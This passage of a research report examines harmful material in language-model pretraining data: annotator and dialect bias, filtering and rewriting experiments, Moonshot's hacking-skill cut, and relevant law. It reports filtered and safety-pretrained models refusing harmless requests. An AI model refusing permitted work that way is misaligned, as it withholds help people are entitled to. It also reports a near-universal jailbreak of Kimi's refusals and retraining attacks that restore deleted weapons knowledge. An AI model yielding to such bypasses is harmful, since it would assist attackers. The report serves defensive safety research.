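National majorities can also hide the views of the people a text is about. Australian and British annotators labelled as hate a complaint that Malays are "holier than thou", but Singaporean annotators did not. Malays are a minority in Singapore, and Lee and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups there. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) recommends recruiting annotators from the communities concerned and replacing the sharp line between hateful and offensive text with a graduated scale.

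Annotators recruited from the same community can still disagree. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to judge texts from C4. The speakers agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text (0.619 on a similar scale). They hardly agreed on whether it was appropriate for a language model to produce (0.188), and not at all on whether it was a harmful stereotype (−0.021).

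### Dialect and identity in filters

When developers train a filter on one group's labels, they apply that group's judgment to everyone's writing. The best-known example concerns African American English, which has its own grammar. In that grammar, "he at home" is a complete sentence.

As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so some of the original labels probably came from misunderstanding. Annotators' values also affected their ratings. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black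 language as toxic.

Word lists caused similar problems. According to Stranisci and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues documented in 2021 that lists like the one used for C4 remove harmless text by sex educators and by gay, lesbian and other queer people.

Deas and colleagues used an automatic classifier to count the African American English documents in C4 before and after its list was applied. The count fell 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the corpus as a whole shrank by only about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million. But the classifier is unreliable. Native speakers recognised the dialect in only 23% of the documents it labelled with at least 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne, so C4's list may have removed a lot of spam along with the genuine writing. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer text filters and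 found that most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English, especially when the African American English text came from social media posts or song lyrics.

Recent filters still treat dialects differently, but not always in the same direction. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators on the same prompts rewritten in several dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 15.58% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.37% in African American English and 43.75% in Chicano English. Its rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell by half for Jamaican English. Another filter caught fewer toxic prompts when they were in dialect. Rewritten prompts may not match how people really write, but a developer can't fix all of these errors by raising or lowering one cut-off, and needs to test each dialect separately.

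Guardrails also flag transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, as Stranisci and colleagues found with the Shutterstock list. In the same sample of already flagged sentences, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of transgender mentions and 43.6% of cisgender ones. For Meta's Llama Guard, the figures were 38.1% and 21.5%. The Hatebase list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%) because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people, so it would also miss real abuse of them.

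The same audit found that Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The rate may be so high because most of those sentences came from one kind of page, so someone should read them before concluding that Llama Guard flags mentions of Central Americans in general.

### The standards that audits use

Audits depend on somebody's standard as much as filters do. Zhang and colleagues' panel used "mainstream Chinese linguistics" as its standard, which can show whether a phrase is common or well formed, but not whether it is harmful. The researchers acknowledged this difficulty in their instructions to labellers, which said that no label was absolutely correct and that labellers should rely on their own understanding.

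Mendu and colleagues acknowledge that their audit covers only English and ignores offences specific to one culture. Two in-house experts labelled its test pages with an agreement score of 0.77, while Lee and colleagues' annotators scored between 0.34 and 0.46 within each country. The tasks differ, and the experts also had detailed guidelines and discussed their disagreements. Their high agreement shows that two people can learn to apply the same rules, but it doesn't show that other people accept those rules.

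Some of the rules concern political disputes. The audit's example of toxic hate is a post about "woke Britain" on a website that opposes transgender activism. The post may well be hateful, but a comment on transgender athletes split D3CODE's eight regions evenly. Readers who disagree about such examples will also disagree about the audit's finding that 4.1% of Common Crawl is toxic.

Commercial guardrails reflect their developers' priorities too. On sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's flags were for politically sensitive topics, while Llama Guard mostly flagged privacy and intellectual property. Across all the sentences, the two guardrails agreed only modestly, with an agreement score of 0.30.

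The standard is hardest to examine in the case of Miyashita, who gave no definition of what made Qwen's vocabulary unfit to print.

### One standard or several

Miyashita wants the AI community to develop "internationally harmonised standards" for what is unacceptable in pretraining corpora, and regulators to consider auditing requirements. A common standard would make audits comparable. Nobody can meaningfully compare Zhang and colleagues' figures with Mendu and colleagues', because the two groups count different things. But Miyashita doesn't say who would write the standard or how they would settle disputes like those above.

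Countries could agree on a definition of harmful material and still disagree about what it covers. Lee and colleagues' annotators all read the same examples and a definition based on the United Nations' description of hate speech, but the labels from all the countries matched on little more than half of the posts. An international standard would therefore also need someone to decide individual cases, and their own culture would affect their decisions. A language model used for this might favour one country's views. GPT-4 matched the American labels 80.6% of the time but the Singaporean ones only 74.7%.

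Translation also makes it harder to identify harmful words. For Meta's machine translation project *No Language Left Behind* (2022), translators produced lists of toxic words in many languages, working mostly from an English prompt. They could add local terms, but even with better instructions and training, they struggled to decide whether some items were slurs.

A more modest option is a shared minimum, a short list of material that nearly every country rejects. Child abuse images are the obvious candidate, and organisations in Canada, Britain and the United States already supply the hash lists that make it practical to find known ones. For other categories, a minimum is useful only if people can recognise the material consistently. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) measured this for tweets with a statistic called kappa:

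$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases on which annotators agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Averaged across languages, kappa was 0.71 for adult content and 0.47 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. For scams it was only 0.25, even though annotators gave the same answer more than 97% of the time. Scams are rare, so annotators who nearly always answer "no" will mostly agree by chance. For example, if chance alone would produce 96% agreement, an actual rate of 97% gives a kappa of 0.25.

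Pornography is easier to recognise than hate speech, but people who agree that a page is pornographic may still disagree about whether a model should learn from it. A shared minimum standard works best where people almost everywhere agree both on what the material is and on whether a model should learn from it, so it would not cover most disputed material.

Regional filters could take local differences into account. They are most useful for disagreements over meaning, where a local speaker knows more. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), for example, describes a search of German, French, Swiss German and Italian training text that used a separate list of abusive terms for each language.

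Regional filters are harder to justify for values. Developers can sort web pages by language fairly easily, but a page in English or Arabic could come from any of dozens of countries, and people in all of them may use the finished model. *Harm or Humor* (2026) labels Arabic and English jokes by the culture of their intended audience, but the same seven volunteers labelled the whole collection, so some probably had to guess at another culture's standards. Telling a model which country to consider may not help either. When Lee and colleagues added "in Singapore" to GPT-4's instructions, its agreement with the Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3%. Newer models may do better. Regional filters could also let governments remove political criticism from training data in the name of local values.

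The remaining option is to let developers choose their own standards but make them publish their definitions. In *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) take the view that conflicting values may all be valid. They ask developers to record what they decided, why, and what they gave up, without saying which decision is right. A useful definition needs more detail than "we remove hate speech". *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) breaks definitions of hate speech into parts, including how to describe the target and whether implied hatred counts. Developers could publish what they chose for each part, with examples of text they would keep and remove.

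A developer that publishes its definition of harmful material could still choose a very permissive one and follow it faithfully. But customers and regulators could then object to the definition, and auditors could check the corpus against it. The most workable arrangement is probably for developers to share a minimum standard for material that almost every country bans, publish their own definitions for the rest, and have local speakers settle what words mean. This would not produce the single standard that Miyashita wants, but developers could start without waiting for an international agreement.

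### Telling a disagreement from an excuse

Published definitions also help an investigator decide whether a claim of cultural difference is genuine. The simplest check is whether the material breaches the developer's own rules. Meta said it removed adult websites from Llama 3's training data. If pages from such a site were found in the corpus, Meta could say its filter had missed them, but it couldn't plausibly say they were there because people disagree about pornography. Similarly, LAION couldn't plausibly have called its high-scoring images a matter of taste, since it had labelled them unsafe.

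The rule should predate the complaint and concern training data. Rules for a chatbot's output can be informative, but they are weaker evidence because a developer may reasonably want a model to recognise an insult without using it. Alibaba's guardrail, Qwen3Guard, labels text as safe, unsafe or, when the judgement depends on context or policy, "controversial". Anyone who has Miyashita's list of words could run it through the guardrail. If it labelled most of them unsafe, Alibaba would struggle to argue that only foreigners object to them, but the argument would be more credible if it labelled them controversial. The guardrail is newer than the Qwen model Miyashita examined, so the result would show Alibaba's later standards, which may differ from those it had when it trained the model.

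If a developer has no written rules that it could have breached, the investigator should look at what it removed from its other data. Suppose it deleted an insult from its English text but kept the exact equivalent in Korean. Unless Korean speakers find the word much milder, the developer considers the insult harmful and probably lacked a good Korean filter. The Korean text then belongs under the inadvertent or known route. If the developer kept the insult in both languages, it may really have a different standard of harm.

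The best evidence of a genuine disagreement is a dated record that someone who knew the language reviewed the material and judged it acceptable under a stated definition. A claim of cultural difference first made after a complaint is much weaker evidence.

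## Choosing between removing, rewriting and correcting later

A developer who finds harmful material can delete it, rewrite it to explain the harm, label it so that the model learns to distinguish it from other text, or leave it in and correct the model in post-training. The right choice depends on how the material entered the corpus, what type of material it is, and when the developer found it. Deleting a page from the corpus does not change a model that has already been trained on it, so the developer can then only adjust that model, withdraw it, or train a new one.

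### Deleting documents

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They scored every document in a corpus with a classifier, removed those above a cut-off, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They trained a second model on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents, which means a shortage of data can't explain the difference in the models' results.

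Chen and colleagues then gave both models multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to such weapons. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so they measured the fall relative to chance:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

The filter's one-third reduction is only 2.9 points, because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points better than guessing. If the 0.4-point margin on each score is a standard error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. The researchers also compared several cut-offs before choosing this one, which tends to exaggerate the reduction.

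The researchers tested six classifiers. The most accurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96 but would have cost too much to run over a whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. When they filtered the data with the two in sequence, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They had measured the classifiers' accuracy on documents written by a language model, and they suspect that real web pages were too different from these. A developer should therefore judge a filter by training a small model on the filtered data, as well as by its F1 score.

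In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment to test whether the effect of deletion lasts. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first kept every document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which was about 92% of the corpus. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove, using 0.83% of the compute needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus.

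O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in WMDP, which is that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. Anthropic's two models scored well below that on the full test, so their results are hard to interpret as a measure of knowledge. O'Brien's team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so that a model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and their unrelated abilities didn't suffer.

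O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the deleted subjects. The filtered models remained resistant for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined person could easily continue for longer. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time. WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though their contents are fairly harmless.

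When the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well, even though their training data lacked those facts. Deletion therefore gives less protection when a model can search the web, although someone who can find the paper through the model could also find it without one.

### Deleting single tokens

Deleting whole documents wastes text when only a few sentences are harmful. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few for dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

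A classifier used the words on both sides of each token to label it as medical or not, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to software. The researchers tested two treatments. With masking, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them.

Removal worked best. With it, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Their scores fell slightly in biology and did not fall in other subjects.

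Token filtering would suit the Chinese news page in mC4 that has gambling spam above and below a normal article. A document filter can only keep or drop the whole page, while a token filter could remove just the spam.

The method depends heavily on accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to the labels, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A stricter cut-off compensates for a poor classifier, but it removes more harmless text and weakens the model overall. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses. In their experiments so far, filtering instead became more effective as the models grew, but the largest had 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

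A developer who filters out too much can correct the mistake later by training the model on the deleted material. Rathi and Radford found that this would be reasonably cheap for the developer, though still expensive for an attacker. Removing knowledge from a finished model is much harder, so it makes sense to leave out a technical subject when the developer is unsure whether it is dangerous, and restore it later for users who need it.

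### Rewriting and labelling

Rewriting keeps the information and changes how the text presents it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and treated it in several ways:

- A language model rewrote risky pages as lectures, podcasts and other formats that explain why the content is sensitive. This produced more than 100 billion tokens.
- For pages with a score of 4 or 5, a language model wrote conversations in which someone asks for harmful help and the other person politely refuses and explains why.
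- The researchers inserted a special marker in harmful passages that stayed in the data. When the finished model writes, a search procedure prefers continuations that are unlikely to lead to the marker.

In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of attacks that produced harmful output fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model did as well as before on standard tests of ability, but it also refused some harmless requests. The drop reflects all the measures combined, so a developer who only rewrites pages shouldn't expect the same result.

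The marker has to be present from the start of training. Maini and colleagues found that adding it to a finished model was less reliable, because further training on harmless data undid its effect.

Rewriting takes more compute than deleting. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per model parameter, and training on one takes about six. Generating 100 billion tokens with the 8-billion-parameter model that Maini and colleagues used would therefore take about 7% of the compute that O'Brien and colleagues needed to train one of their models. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues used took less than 1% of that training compute.

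A rewrite can also lose the facts it is supposed to keep. In an example from Maini and colleagues, the original is an archive page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The page records the place, the date, the number of victims and the popularity of such postcards as souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees. The excerpt they print has none of the facts recorded on the page, and the original doesn't mention trees. The archive page was not promoting harm, so it would have been best to leave it unchanged.

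Rewriting weapons instructions doesn't make them safe if the rewrite preserves the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried replacing the facts with false ones by adding deliberately wrong biology papers to the training data. This worked no better than deletion, and it often raised the scores of models trained on filtered data when they were tested on questions about biological threats. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

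### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

In October 2026 the Chinese AI company Moonshot announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. It also published a comparison with a version trained with that material, which companies rarely do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

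| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cut | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The tasks are difficult. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that they involve recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and that the model has three attempts to run its own code on the target.

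The cut doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still has more than four-fifths of the uncut version's improvement over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points).

According to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Moonshot said when it announced the model that it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The cut did not make the model safe to give to a would-be hacker, but it made a difference by Moonshot's modest standard, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test and the released one doesn't.

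Two things probably limited the effect. Moonshot traced the hacking ability to security content in general data from the middle of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both but kept general coding tasks, and finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. The removal also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it presumably retained anything K3 had learned about security in pretraining. A coding model pretrained from scratch without security text would show which of the two mattered more.

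### Why deletion suits some material better

O'Brien and colleagues successfully removed knowledge by filtering, but Longpre and Li's teams found that models pretrained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity or harder to steer away from it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters were meant to remove different things. Knowledge of how to alter a virus is precise and comes from a few documents. If those documents are missing, the model can't work out the facts from the rest of the web. But insulting someone requires no special facts, and a model that has learned ordinary English already has nearly all the words and grammar it needs to do so.

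They call this speculation but have some evidence for it. They tested versions of a model from *Safety Pretraining*, which was filtered for harmful content in general, and found that it didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models.

Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment supports the same distinction. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions about as often. A model trained without medical terms can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic text looks familiar because its words also appear in harmless sentences, so a model needs toxic examples to learn the difference.

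The unfamiliarity rule is crude, however, because the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer would have trouble making a model refuse one deleted subject but discuss another. In this experiment, the model trained with document filtering also refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so a developer who deletes documents should test the finished chatbot for needless refusals.

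Hacking requires precise knowledge of particular flaws, but a good programmer can discover new ones, so deleting every text about attacks from the training data would still leave the model with much of the ability. For skills like this, developers can reduce the risk by filtering but should expect to rely mainly on controlling who can use the model and for what.

### Whether post-training is enough

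Miyashita found the same clusters of obscene words in Qwen's output matrix before and after post-training. Post-training may still have made those words much less likely to appear in Qwen's answers, because it can do so by changing the hidden states without changing the words' rows in the matrix. Testing this would require giving both versions of Qwen the same prompts and counting the obscene words in their answers.

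Experiments on other models show that post-training can change behaviour a great deal. For instance, preference training made Li and colleagues' 4chan model much less toxic. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model solves 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks, so ignorance can't explain its refusals for hacking, at least. The researchers also found a simple way around the refusals that worked on almost every request.

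Post-training can also suppress knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on a dangerous subject and tries to preserve it elsewhere. In direct tests, it worked about as well as filtering the documents out of the pretraining data. But when they trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A company that trains an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident.

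Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. They compared it with RMU, another method for making a finished model forget a subject, and measured how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, models with documents deleted needed 1.5 times as much text as RMU models, and models with tokens removed needed 13 times as much. The durability of deletion may therefore depend on how thorough it is. The two experiments also used different subjects and forgetting methods, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

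Post-training corrects a model's everyday behaviour but does not remove the knowledge stored in it. Everyday behaviour may matter most to a company that runs the only copy of a model. For open weights and dangerous knowledge, post-training alone is too easy to undo.

Filtering and circuit breaking also work well together. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous facts supplied in a prompt, which filtering can't do. Models with both protections resisted the widest range of attacks, but no model withstood retraining combined with supplied facts.

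### Matching the remedy to the route

When harmful material has entered inadvertently, developers usually need to delete it from the next corpus and repair the filter that missed it. The existing model may need post-training in the meantime. The urgency depends on the harm. Developers can leave a few insults until they train the next model, but working instructions for making a weapon may justify withdrawing the existing one.

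Deleting material that enters by the known route often takes little effort, and the developer should commit to a specific training run as the first without it. Fixing the behaviour in post-training is a reasonable stopgap but a poor reason to train another model on the same data.

When a developer has kept toxic text on purpose, labels and post-training are better options than deletion, which would defeat that purpose. This reasoning doesn't extend to weapons instructions, because a model can refuse a request for a recipe without knowing the recipe, as the experiment with medical questions suggests.

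Developers can change post-training without repeating pretraining, which is an advantage when material is disputed. They can keep the text, apply different definitions of harm in different markets, and revise those definitions after complaints. Labels can help too, but a single "harmful" label builds one definition into the model from the start. Separate labels for categories such as sexual content and religious insult would leave more choices open.

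Two kinds of material are exceptions. Child sexual abuse images have to be deleted and reported however they entered the data, and rewriting, labelling or post-training are not acceptable substitutes. Cleaning the corpus doesn't remove polluted tokens, because they are in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

| Material | Likely route | Remedy | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | Inadvertent | Delete and report; consider withdrawing models trained on them | Scan the final files again with current hash lists and a classifier |
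| Weapons instructions | Inadvertent or known | Delete documents or passages before pretraining, then add post-training | Ask questions that can't be guessed, then repeat after retraining and with the facts supplied |
| Hacking material | Known or deliberate | Filter from the start of pretraining and control access to the model | Compare versions with and without the material on the same tasks |
| Hate speech kept for a purpose | Deliberate | Label or rewrite it, then use post-training | Measure toxic output and recognition of abuse, including after harmless retraining |
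| Gambling and pornographic spam | Inadvertent | Delete the passages and keep the clean text around them | Read a random sample, and build a test tokeniser to look for spam phrases |
| Polluted tokens | Known, once reported | Split them into shorter tokens, or use a new vocabulary for the next model | Ask the model to copy and translate the phrases |
| Planted propaganda | Inadvertent, then known | Exclude the websites and traceable copies, and block them in search | Search the corpus for the copied text, and question the model with search off |
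| Words or views whose harm people dispute | Disputed | Keep them under a published definition and adjust behaviour in post-training | Have local speakers judge the model's answers |

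## What the law requires for each route

No international framework governs training data, but national, state and EU laws can still compel disclosure. By May 2026, regulators in China had been able to demand explanations of training data for almost three years. The European Union had required public summaries since August 2025, and California since January 2026. Miyashita wrote in May 2026 that there was "no mechanism to compel disclosure or remediation" under any of the four routes, but this doesn't follow from the lack of an international framework. All these rules have large gaps, and the public can't learn from them how much harmful material remains in a corpus, which is what an investigator most wants to know.

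### China's limits on illegal content

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have been binding since August 2023. Article 19 requires a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data when regulators ask. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report the matter. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to a company that only does research.

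A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adds detail. It took effect on November 1, 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists the standard as recommended rather than mandatory, but the standard spells out duties that are themselves binding. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains this about an earlier draft, which it matches to articles 4 and 7 of the Interim Measures.

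ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces the wording of the standard's May 2024 draft, which requires developers to assess a source before collecting from it and bars them from collecting if over 5% of the data is "illegal and unhealthy". The final version keeps the 5% threshold, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

Bailong's developers removed about 90% of the Chinese part of OSCAR 23.01 for sexual content, so it would fail by a wide margin. The Chinese text in mC4, at 2.14% polluted, might well pass. A lot depends on what counts as a source. If the whole crawl is one source, clean sites offset polluted ones. If each website is a source, the developer has to assess millions of sites and drop the spam sites.

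There is also a check on the finished corpus. The standard's February 2024 predecessor, in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, defined the pass rate as the percentage of samples free of 31 listed risks. People had to read at least 4,000 random samples, and at least 96% had to pass. Software had to check at least 10% of the data, with a pass rate of at least 98%.

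The human check allows 160 bad samples in 4,000. Mendu and colleagues found that 4.1% of English pages in Common Crawl were toxic, which would give 164 bad samples on average. By their definition, the unfiltered crawl would pass this check about four times in ten. The automated check is stricter and allows only 2%. A filter that finds 81% of the toxic pages, as HarmFormer did in testing, would flag 3.3% of the crawl. However, the Chinese list also includes political risks, such as inciting subversion of state power, that Mendu and colleagues didn't count.

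Neither pass rate says much about rare material such as abuse images, which a sample of 4,000 would almost certainly miss.

Under a companion standard, developers should attach source information, such as web addresses, to every sample and search the data with a list of at least 10,000 keywords, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. NCMEC found this kind of source information missing from Amazon's reports.

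### What the Chinese inspections found

On December 6, 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security published the results of a year of AI model inspections. Inspectors found fault with how more than 60% of the firms obtained, labelled or used their training data, according to *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), an article relaying the bureau's statement on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. That figure could include companies with clean data but no record of its origin, so it doesn't measure how many trained on harmful material.

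Faisal's *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (2026) points out that the bureau didn't say how many companies it had inspected, didn't name any and announced no penalties. The 60% could therefore be 12 companies or several hundred. But the police have a wide remit. MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026) reports that the new inspection rules replace those of 2018 and cover data processing and algorithms more explicitly.

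In the statement, the bureau faulted one leading developer for leaving the vetting and training of its data labellers entirely to suppliers and knowing nothing about either. It also warned that a policy a company can't prove it carried out may become evidence of mismanagement. Under Miyashita's scheme, a developer that didn't notice a problem needs better tools, but the Chinese police may find it at fault for missing records alone.

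The bureau also said that a company offering the public a service built on somebody else's model has to register and assess that service separately. Many such companies had wrongly assumed that the model developer's registration covered them. If such a rule had applied to LAION-5B, the organisations that used it could not have blamed one another so easily.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has gone beyond inspection to remediation. Its account of a campaign that began in April 2026, 网信中国's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), records that officials took down nine open-source datasets, but doesn't name them or explain what was wrong with them. In September the regulator said that training content for chatbots including Alibaba's Qwen was being reviewed more strictly, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), but it gave no figures.

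The only criminal case in these sources concerns AI output. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that prosecutors charged the founder of the Alien Chat service over pornography that its AI generated. CSET questions how enforceable the stricter parts of the data standard are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### What the European Union makes developers disclose

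The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to describe their training data, but it has no general ban on harmful text in that data. Under Article 53, developers must publish a summary using a template from the European Commission. They must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Small companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

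The template has a short section where the developer describes measures for removing illegal content, such as blocklists and classifiers. The developer doesn't have to report how much these measures missed, so one that ran a blocklist over Common Crawl and never checked the result could still fill in the section truthfully. The domain list won't help much with spam either, because most spam sites are probably too small to appear on it.

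Developers must also keep more detailed, unpublished documentation for the Commission's AI Office, including where the data came from, how they filtered it and how they looked for unsuitable sources. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

The voluntary code of practice from July 2025 makes the documentation more specific. Developers use its form to describe how they looked for unsuitable data, including child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most powerful models, lists filtering training data as an example of a safeguard. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both still have to comply with the act.

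The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to comply, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act covers breaches committed "intentionally or negligently", so a developer can be fined without having meant to break the rules.

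These powers contradict Miyashita on disclosure, but only partly on remediation. The Commission can punish a developer for describing its data badly, but a developer that accurately describes a corpus full of lawful racist text has met its duty under Article 53. The Commission would probably have to show that such a corpus created a systemic risk before it could force changes, and it is hard to imagine gambling slogans creating one.

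Someone who finds harmful material in a European model's data should therefore compare it with the published summary. If the summary describes a filter that would obviously have caught the material, the discrepancy is worth reporting. Companies that build on the model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office.

### Disclosure in the United States

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. A developer that offers such a system to Californians must post a summary of its training datasets. The summary must state where the data came from, what types it includes, and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it. The law doesn't list harmful content among the required disclosures, so a summary will mention pornography or hate speech only if the developer describes filtering it.

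xAI sued to stop the law at the end of 2025. It argued that requiring a summary would violate the Constitution by taking its trade secrets without compensation and compelling it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI's argument has some merit for a company whose choice of sources gives it an advantage. It is weaker for harmful material, because a developer could report how many documents its staff sampled after filtering, and how many were harmful, without naming its sources.

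American regulators can also make companies delete models. A 2021 Federal Trade Commission settlement required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. That case was about privacy and misleading statements. The same reasoning might apply to a developer that advertised a filter it never ran, but not to one that made no claims about filtering.

### Child abuse images and what the holder knows

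For child sexual abuse material, the law requires far more than disclosure, and a developer's liability depends mainly on whether it knew it had the material. US federal law bans knowing possession for any purpose, so even a developer that recognised an abuse image and kept it to train a detector could be guilty.

The statute has a defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. The defence would not cover a scan like Amazon's, which found more than 4,000.

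Online service providers also have to report abuse images to NCMEC once they have "actual knowledge" of them. Since 2024, a large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence and $1 million for a later one. The statute doesn't require providers to search for such images. The duty applies to providers of communication and computing services, which may not include a company that only collects web data and trains models. Amazon and Google provide such services, but it isn't clear that the duty covers images they collected themselves from the public web.

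A provider has considerable legal protection when it handles abuse images in order to report them. A small developer, such as a university group, that finds the same images in a public dataset may have neither that protection nor a duty to report, so it should get legal advice at once.

British law also depends on knowledge, but it covers suspicion too. Downloading an indecent photograph of a child counts as "making" it. In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that the person must have acted deliberately, knowing that the image was, or was likely to be, an indecent image of a child. For the separate offence of possession, people have a defence if they hadn't seen the image and had no cause to suspect what it was. A developer whose scanner has flagged a file clearly has cause to suspect it. It is less clear whether a developer has cause merely because it copied images from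 a pornographic website.

Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the British government can authorise tests that show what a model can do, but not what it was trained on. A model might combine adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children and fail the test even though its training data contained no abuse images. An investigator therefore can't infer from a failed test that the training data contained illegal material, let alone how such material got there.

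### How degrees of fault fit the routes

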